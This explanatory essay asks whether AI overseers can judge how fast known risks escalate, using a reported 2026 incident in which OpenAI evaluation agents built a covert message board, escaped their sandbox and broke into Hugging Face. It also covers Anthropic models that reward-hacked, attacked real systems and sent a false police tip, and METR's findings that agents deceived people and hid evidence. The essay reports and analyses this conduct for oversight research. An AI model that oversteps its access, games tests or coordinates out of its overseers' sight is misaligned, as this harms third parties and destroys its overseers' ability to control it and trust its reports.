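# Can overseers anticipate how fast a risk they already see will escalate?

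## What does it mean to see a risk but misjudge its speed?

AI overseers are the people and organizations responsible for noticing risks from AI systems and acting on them, such as a company's safety and security staff, outside testers and regulators. Much of their work concerns risks that somebody has already identified, such as the help a model might give to a hacker or to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The uncertainty with these risks is in how they will escalate, meaning how their severity or scale will grow. An overseer can describe a risk correctly and still be badly wrong about how soon it will become serious. If it grows faster than expected, countermeasures arrive late, and if it grows more slowly, people live with burdensome restrictions that prevent little harm.

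Governments face a more general form of this difficulty, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting early can therefore entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. If governments knew how fast a risk would escalate, they would also know how long they could safely wait.

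Many of the newer risks come from AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that agents do this with little or no human oversight, for example when they create files, act on the web or delegate work to other agents.

Overseers learn what agents can do mainly through evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, sets models hacking tasks and compares the results with the time a human expert would need. It uses the success rates to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's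 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Companies use such results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve.

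### Five steps that are easy to run together

When people say an overseer "saw it coming", they may mean that the overseer noticed the risk, rated its current severity correctly, estimated how fast it was growing, estimated how large it could become, or acted. Noticing a risk does not guarantee any of the other four.

Noticing a risk is already hard. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. AISI's work on hacking shows how much an overseer still has to do after noticing a risk.

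The institute first has to measure what models can do now. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates the models' abilities. Without the limit, models succeed at so many of its tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon. An overseer who took the limited figure at face value would underestimate today's danger, even before estimating how fast it will grow.

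AISI estimates growth by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. The curve describes past results, and AISI cautions that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

How large a risk can become is a separate problem from how fast it grows. AISI also runs two simulated attacks on whole networks, and a recent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. But the networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started inside them. AISI says its evidence does not establish how these abilities carry over to defended, real-world systems. Two overseers could therefore agree on the growth rate while one expects trouble for small firms and the other for power grids.

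Action can fail even when all four judgements are good, for example because of a staff shortage. It can also succeed without them. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. To make that decision, the companies had to assess the current risk but not how fast it was growing.

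These distinctions matter most when the public record contains only the decision. In June 2026, for example, on-call staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board and let the evaluation continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That decision alone does not show whether the staff underrated the danger as it stood that day or underrated how fast it would grow.

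### Months and hours

AI risks escalate over months as capabilities grow, and over hours or days during an incident. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July and were inside the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, on 11 July.

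The fast process depends on the slow one, since an agent cannot break into a server until some model has acquired the skill. But an overseer may judge one well and the other poorly, and the two call for different arrangements. A committee that meets every quarter can follow a capability trend, but it meets too rarely to help during a break-in.

A little arithmetic covers both cases. Let T be the doubling time, the time that the risk takes to double. Let L be the response lag, the time from the first sign of the risk to the moment when a countermeasure takes effect. If the risk grows by a constant percentage, then

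growth during the lag = 2^(L/T)

because L/T is the number of doublings that fit into the lag. Take a safeguard that needs 12 months to build. With a doubling time of 8 months, one and a half doublings fit into the year, and the finished safeguard faces 2.8 times the original level of risk. With a doubling time of 4 months, three doublings fit, and it faces 8 times the original level. A team that planned for the slower pace and met the faster one would be short by a factor of nearly three.

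Both doubling times are plausible. The first is AISI's estimate from November 2025. The second is close to the 4 to 4.2 months that AISI derives for software tasks using data from METR, a research non-profit that also measures time horizons. The exact figure depends on whether the calculation includes Mythos Preview. The table shows the growth during the lag for both doubling times and for AISI's figure from February 2026.

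| Response lag | T = 8 months | T = 4.7 months | T = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times | 64 times |

The doubling time hardly matters in the top row, where an overseer who can respond within a month can misjudge the speed by a factor of two and lose very little. In the bottom row, the same mistake is the difference between 8 and 64. Misjudging speed does harm mainly when the response is slow, so the two have to be considered together.

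The formula assumes that T is constant, but AISI's estimate of it changed within three months, and two later models did substantially better than even the faster trend implied. The formula also assumes that risk doubles whenever the time horizon does. AISI measures the length of tasks, and nobody has shown that a model with twice the time horizon does twice the harm. The harm could grow by less than that or by much more.

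The formula also puts no limit on growth, which matters a great deal on the timescale of incidents. Suppose an intrusion doubles its reach every 12 hours in a company that reviews its security logs once a week. By the formula, it would double 14 times between reviews, growing by a factor of 16,384. No real intrusion would grow that much, because it would run out of machines to take over long before anybody opened the logs. The useful question for that company is how much an intruder could reach in total.

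A long lag does not always mean harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "control lag" for a similar comparison of the usual time between consequential changes to AI systems in use with the time an adequate response takes. The paper fairly cautions that safeguards do not necessarily fail when changes come faster than responses. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer can hold the system back until the response is ready. A company may also have left itself a safety buffer, a margin between the level at which it acts and the level it regards as dangerous. The 12-month example describes a system that stays in use and keeps improving while work on the safeguard continues.

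### What counts as evidence of a wrong estimate

A late response can be a failure even when the person who saw the risk did not misjudge its speed. This happens in at least two common situations. An overseer may have judged the speed correctly and raised a warning, only for a manager to overrule it. Or the people with the power to act may never have heard what others knew. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May 2026, and that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled the security response on 5 July.

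If an overseer predicts that a risk will grow rapidly and intervenes, and the risk then stays small, the prediction was not necessarily too high, because the intervention may have worked.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the overseer believed at the time, and people are poor at reconstructing that once they know the outcome, a problem psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic experiments date from 1975 and are described in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the original paper. Students read passages of about 150 words on an unfamiliar historical event or clinical case, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been,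 given the passage.

One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. This was the widest gap in the experiment. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether the report was true or false.

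The students also judged the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this detail 4.28 when they knew no outcome, 5.78 when they believed the British had won, and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkhas had. An early alert in a security log may well seem more relevant, too, once everybody knows that a break-in followed.

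Asking people to ignore the outcome they had been told did little good. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. Any outsider who reviews an overseer's decision after an accident is attempting the same task as the students in the third experiment.

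People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in a related study estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for events they believed had happened, and lower estimates for the rest.

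The effect is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the bias among 890 participants, with a medium effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all the comparisons. Pinto's null result (2024) is described in almost the same words, so the two failures may not be independent. However, a large literature supports the bias on other tasks. Fischhoff's own retrospect, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), covers findings of the bias in a wide variety of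 experimental and real-world settings, and reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

A statement written and dated beforehand does not depend on anyone's memory, so it avoids errors of recall, however large those errors are. We can therefore roughly rank the evidence on how well overseers judge speed by how little it relies on memory.

In a scored forecast, a forecaster gives a number in answer to a question with fixed wording and a deadline, and somebody later compares that number with what happened. These forecasts have limited relevance to overseers because the people who answer forecasting surveys are seldom the people on call when an alert arrives.

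Published estimates that their authors later revised come second. AISI's 8-month doubling time is a good example because the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put it on the public record, so it can't be changed unnoticed. But it was an estimate of past growth, not a forecast, and a later revision can result from new models or better tests as easily as from a mistake. Not every revision should therefore count as a failed forecast.

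Timelines that investigators reconstruct after an incident hold the most detail and are often the only evidence on the scale of hours, but they rank last as evidence because the investigators already know how the incident ended. OpenAI, for example, used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitoring better at finding the behaviour in question. This is sensible for tracing causes, but what the improved monitoring finds is a poor guide to what staff could have seen in June. Within such a timeline, a timestamped alert or a message from the day itself is better evidence than a later account of what people understood. The set of incidents with timelines is also skewed, because investigators write up the warnings that came before a disaster, and usually nobody writes a timeline when staff rate a warning as minor and turn out to be right. A collection of incident reports will therefore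 make overseers look worse at judging speed than they are.

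## What did OpenAI's staff make of the warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI published a reconstructed timeline of this kind on 26 August 2026, in a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The report times the agents' actions to the minute but has much less on what employees thought and decided. Employees saw the agents' message board twice, in late May and on 27 June, but the report's table of key events omits both occasions and the text covers them in only a few sentences. There is therefore little evidence about the overseers' judgement, and most of it comes from OpenAI itself.

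At the time of the break-in, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in a sandbox that was supposed to have no route to the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The break-in was mainly the work of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never planned to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model has solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and they exchanged ideas on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages.

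The table sets the agents' main actions beside what employees are known to have seen or decided.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What employees saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the board | No reaction on record |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this date, an internal team noticed board activity and forbidden internet access |
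| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the package server | No reaction on record |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced the alert to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Kept the server so busy that it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | No internet access on record | Staff brought a rebuilt server online and restarted the evaluations |
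| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new board | No reaction on record |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reaction on record |
| 19–20 July | Broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop the evaluation and then to connect it with Hugging Face |

The break-in began about 46 days after the internal team's observation and 14 days after the on-call decision. The July repair gained much less time, as agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

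### The decision to let the evaluation continue

A security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. The on-call staff correctly identified the cause, but advised on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, they linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.

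OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, but there are plausible reasons for it. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an agent that scans a network may seem to be doing the test as intended. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that it usually patches. It also trains its models to talk to one another through an official tool, so communication between agents was not alarming in itself. Staff who regularly saw all of this could easily have taken the board for another oddity.

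The on-call staff also seem to have missed the most serious fact, which was that agents had gained administrator rights on the server and created two accounts for themselves the evening before the alert. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account only on 5 July, when they investigated again. So the danger on 27 June was already worse than the on-call staff had judged, and their advice would have been wrong even if the agents had made no further progress.

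### The repair in early July

The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the underlying flaw to the software's developer. At midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. Anyone who checked the logs that day would have had some reason to think the repair was working.

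Staff restarted the evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet by a new route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The repair fixed the server but did not change the agents. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the new board had been trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. When it later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI graded the cases by severity only after the break-in. An overseer who had done so earlier would have seen the risk escalating, which a count of all cases would not have shown.

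### The break-in and its discovery

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face production machine at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in a single worker (one of the many processes that handle data on the platform) to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

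The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned different actions, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and one agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

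By then the attack had been over for a week. METR, which examined it with the safety organisation Redwood Research, says it wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended then, and no decision by OpenAI's responders is known to have determined how far the attack went.

### How the known scale grew

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a fuller account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and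 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack.

These figures show roughly how fast the board grew. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message, which is between five and six doublings from a single agent. Growing from 50 to 1,200 took fewer than five further doublings, spread over several days. Anyone who had measured the growth on the first evening and projected it forward would have predicted, within a day, more agents than OpenAI was running. Much of the later growth came from OpenAI launching new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so a responder on 8 July would have learned more from the number of agents due to start that week than from any doubling time.

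METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it offers almost no evidence of what employees made of the board in May or June, because the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope. METR acknowledges other limits too. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable, and their data lack a small share of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR admits that wanting to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected how it drafted and edited the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

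Hugging Face counted differently and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. By Hugging Face's account, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The agents' aim was narrow, and agents with the same access and a broader aim could have done far more damage.

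The number of known incidents also grew. OpenAI's August report said that agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company spent the following months reviewing its agents' activity and notifying affected organisations. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state's complaint says that OpenAI had by then disclosed 27 losses of control to the public and more than 80 to investigators. The outlet notes that this does not mean 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the claim.

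Much of the rise from one known incident to more than 80 in four months probably reflects OpenAI searching through old records. Without dates for all the incidents, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from the agents behaving worse and how much from the company getting better at detecting it.

### Did staff misjudge the speed?

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, and California prosecutors allege that it "ignored or missed" them. Both accusations combine two different failures. Better detection would help an overseer who misses a sign, but one who sees it and carries on needs better judgement or different priorities. OpenAI employees did see the board at least twice.

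No public document records how fast OpenAI's staff expected the problem to grow, so it is unclear whether they misjudged its speed. The on-call staff may have thought that the agents would need months to do harm, or they may never have considered the question. On 27 June, they demonstrably misjudged how severe the situation was that day.

The speed of the escalation is a poor excuse for the delay that began in May. OpenAI's employees had already seen agents on the internet without permission, and 46 days was long enough for even a committee that met monthly to discuss it.

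The restart on 7 July is the best candidate for a misjudgment of how fast agents could escape again. Staff would probably not have restarted the evaluations one or two days after the repair if they had expected agents to find a new way out within a day. But they may have believed that no way out remained and the risk was gone, which would have left them no reason to ask how fast it would return. OpenAI now advises other organisations to stop assuming that the attention of human attackers limits the pace of a sophisticated attack. OpenAI may have made that assumption itself, though it does not say so.

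A fast response mattered most once the break-in had begun. On 19 July responders took five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first shutdowns. If the first command on 11 July had triggered an alert and they had responded at the same speed, they would have begun to intervene less than halfway through the 13 hours. That might have kept the agents out of some of Hugging Face's systems, but to prevent the break-in, staff would have needed to act on what they knew in May, June or early July.

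### Did the warning reach the people who could weigh it?

The evidence points more to a failure of communication. Employees had seen the board twice by early July, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the response on 5 and 6 July, when the company chose its repair, did not know the board existed. Had they known that agents were pooling their discoveries, they would have had reason to doubt that a repaired server would stay secure, because any agent that found a new weakness could tell all the others.

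It is unclear at what point the warning stopped being passed on. OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed the board in May or say whether the team told anybody. Nor does it explain why response leaders still did not know, eight days later, about a finding its own responders made on 27 June.

One likely reason is that the case belonged partly to security and partly to research on model behaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. Security staff who find an intruder in a server want to know how it got in so they can close the gap, while researchers who study model behaviour would want to know why the agents kept trying to get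 out and whether they would try again. The early July repair fits the security view, and it failed because the agents tried again.

OpenAI's plans support the same explanation. The company intends to define which behaviours staff must refer to others, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and to decide who may pause a run. Presumably these things were less clear in June. But a company might prefer to admit to muddled communication than to bad priorities, so its choice of remedies is weak evidence about the cause.

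Poor communication also explains the events of July better than those of June. The on-call staff knew about the board and still let the evaluation run. If they had told every leader in the company, they would presumably have said they thought it was safe to continue, and a busy leader might well have accepted that.

### Did managers put the schedule first?

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. The reporters saw the messages, in which the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no additional security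 measures followed.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and that it has internal channels for reporting them. He said the company was still developing its security practices and recognised "a need to move faster".

In the emails, executives gave the release date as a reason to press on after a safety warning. The emails do not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. The article does not date them exactly or connect them to the message board, and nothing published so far suggests that the responders felt deadline pressure. The quick restart on 7 July would be consistent with such pressure, but equally with confidence in the repair.

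The emails may also explain why OpenAI had so little information. OpenAI acknowledges that it had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in agents that write code inside the company, and less in research work. The two employees had complained about monitoring during tests, which were part of that less-monitored work. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is true, the improvement the employees wanted could have made a difference.

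The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI expanded the system with hindsight. The on-call staff had also already received an alert 14 days before the break-in and decided not to stop the run. An extra day's notice helps only if the person who receives it acts, which is presumably why OpenAI now also expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

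Other employees say they had raised concerns too. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what agents think, and that he believed he was fired for these warnings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the firings had anything to do with safety concerns. According to KJZZ, the company says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak's statement does not say whom he warned or whether he did so before July, so it adds little to the case about the schedule. The three also say the firings have frightened their former colleagues. If so, the people who were on call in June may not speak publicly for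 a long time.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further than the newspaper, calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead with testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it has yet to prove. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, so the state may have had few internal documents about the June decision.

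OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in intervening quickly. Neither reply addresses the allegation that executives turned down a request for better monitoring because of a release date.

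A later incident helps distinguish between the explanations. On 20 September, according to the complaint as IBTimes UK describes it, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the allegation is accurate, ignorance of the danger is unlikely to explain the delay, because by September the company knew how fast agents could move and its leaders had every reason to watch for this behaviour. Reluctance to interrupt training might explain it, but so might the time people ordinarily need to review an alert when there is no automatic stop. The delay was still much shorter than the 22 days between the June alert and the shutdown on 19 July.

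## Did Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR judge the speed better?

Anthropic and METR have written down more of their expectations than OpenAI has, so their expectations can be compared with what followed. Both recognised in the spring of 2026 that the danger from agents was increasing, and both were later surprised by how serious it had become. But neither published a rate of growth, so it is much easier to show that they misjudged severity than speed.

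### What Anthropic did in the spring

Most of what is known about events at Anthropic in the spring comes from the company's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Anthropic published it a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems, so it was describing its own foresight when it already knew the outcome.

Several of the measures concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards from a scorer. The tasks and their scorers are called environments. If an environment is flawed, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

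In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a point before the model had learned these habits.

By spring the problem had grown. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to judge each one that the automated monitors flagged. It also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

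That same month the security team began a company-wide effort because, in Anthropic's words, "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's use of agents had outgrown its monitoring. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for going back to their old work.

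If Anthropic's account is accurate, this was good judgement. The security team compared how fast the danger and the defences were growing, and seeing that a gap is widening does not require knowing either rate precisely. But the comparison does not show when the gap will cause harm, and Anthropic has published no estimate of that from the time.

### What the measures missed

Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. In four cases, a misconfiguration gave models internet access during hacking tests built by the same outside partner, and the models attacked real systems, although their instructions said they had no internet access.

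Anthropic published a longer assessment of these incidents on 9 September. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The earliest incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, but a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident, and Anthropic found it only in August. So when the security team decided in April that exposure was outgrowing defences, one of the company's models had already broken into somebody else's systems, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known.

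Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had already seen milder forms of the two faults it now blames: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. But it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It writes that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these faults can be, so it had underestimated a risk it already knew about.

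On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Reviewers also dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These dismissals resemble the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave in June, when they too had a correct alert. Anthropic does not say how many flags its reviewers dismissed or how many of those dismissals were right. If most flags were false, dismissing one was a reasonable bet.

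Anthropic suspects that its spring measures prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and to satisfy a grader it gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is decent evidence that bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the freeze achieved, because without the freeze Anthropic would have trained on a mixture of good and bad environments.

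Anthropic's later tests also suggest that the danger has not grown steadily. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, but the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's released models. An overseer tracking the average would have seen improvement, even as one outlying model did more damage than any before it. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulated results apply to the real world.

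More cases emerged in October, though Anthropic says their impact was limited. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while producing examples of how to use web pages. The message was classified as spam. Anthropic then restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked, a broader step than it had taken in August.

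### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates its risks in periodic reports. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) is especially useful because it predates the summer's disclosures. The report rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low". On sabotage, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 had no consistent dangerous goals and was not deceptive enough to invalidate the tests. It added that serious harm would become "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight.

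The wording was less reassuring by August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, a trend fitted to earlier models would give little notice of the change.

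The change from "very low" to low is clearer for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two ratings are harder to compare because Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous risk report.

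These ratings have no numbers attached, so a step from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. The higher rating in August also does not prove that the February one was wrong, since Anthropic had more capable models by then.

Outside review of the misalignment rating has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to the commentator thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's method but affirmed that risk is low.

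### What METR expected

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

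METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents, some of which involved attempts to hide the evidence. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

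METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. They did well at work where progress is easy to check, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

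METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months". This is the closest either overseer came to forecasting speed. But the forecast has no deadline or measure of robustness, so a fourfold increase by July and a modest one by December could both count as correct.

METR also took 64 days to publish its report, from the end of its assessment on 16 March to 19 May. If capabilities double every 4 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. OpenAI's agents posted the first message on their board a week before publication. METR could hardly have known this, but its report was already out of date as a description of the present when it came out.

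The companies had some influence over what METR published. None could veto the report, but each could withdraw without explanation and redact its own private information. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

### How soon would anyone notice?

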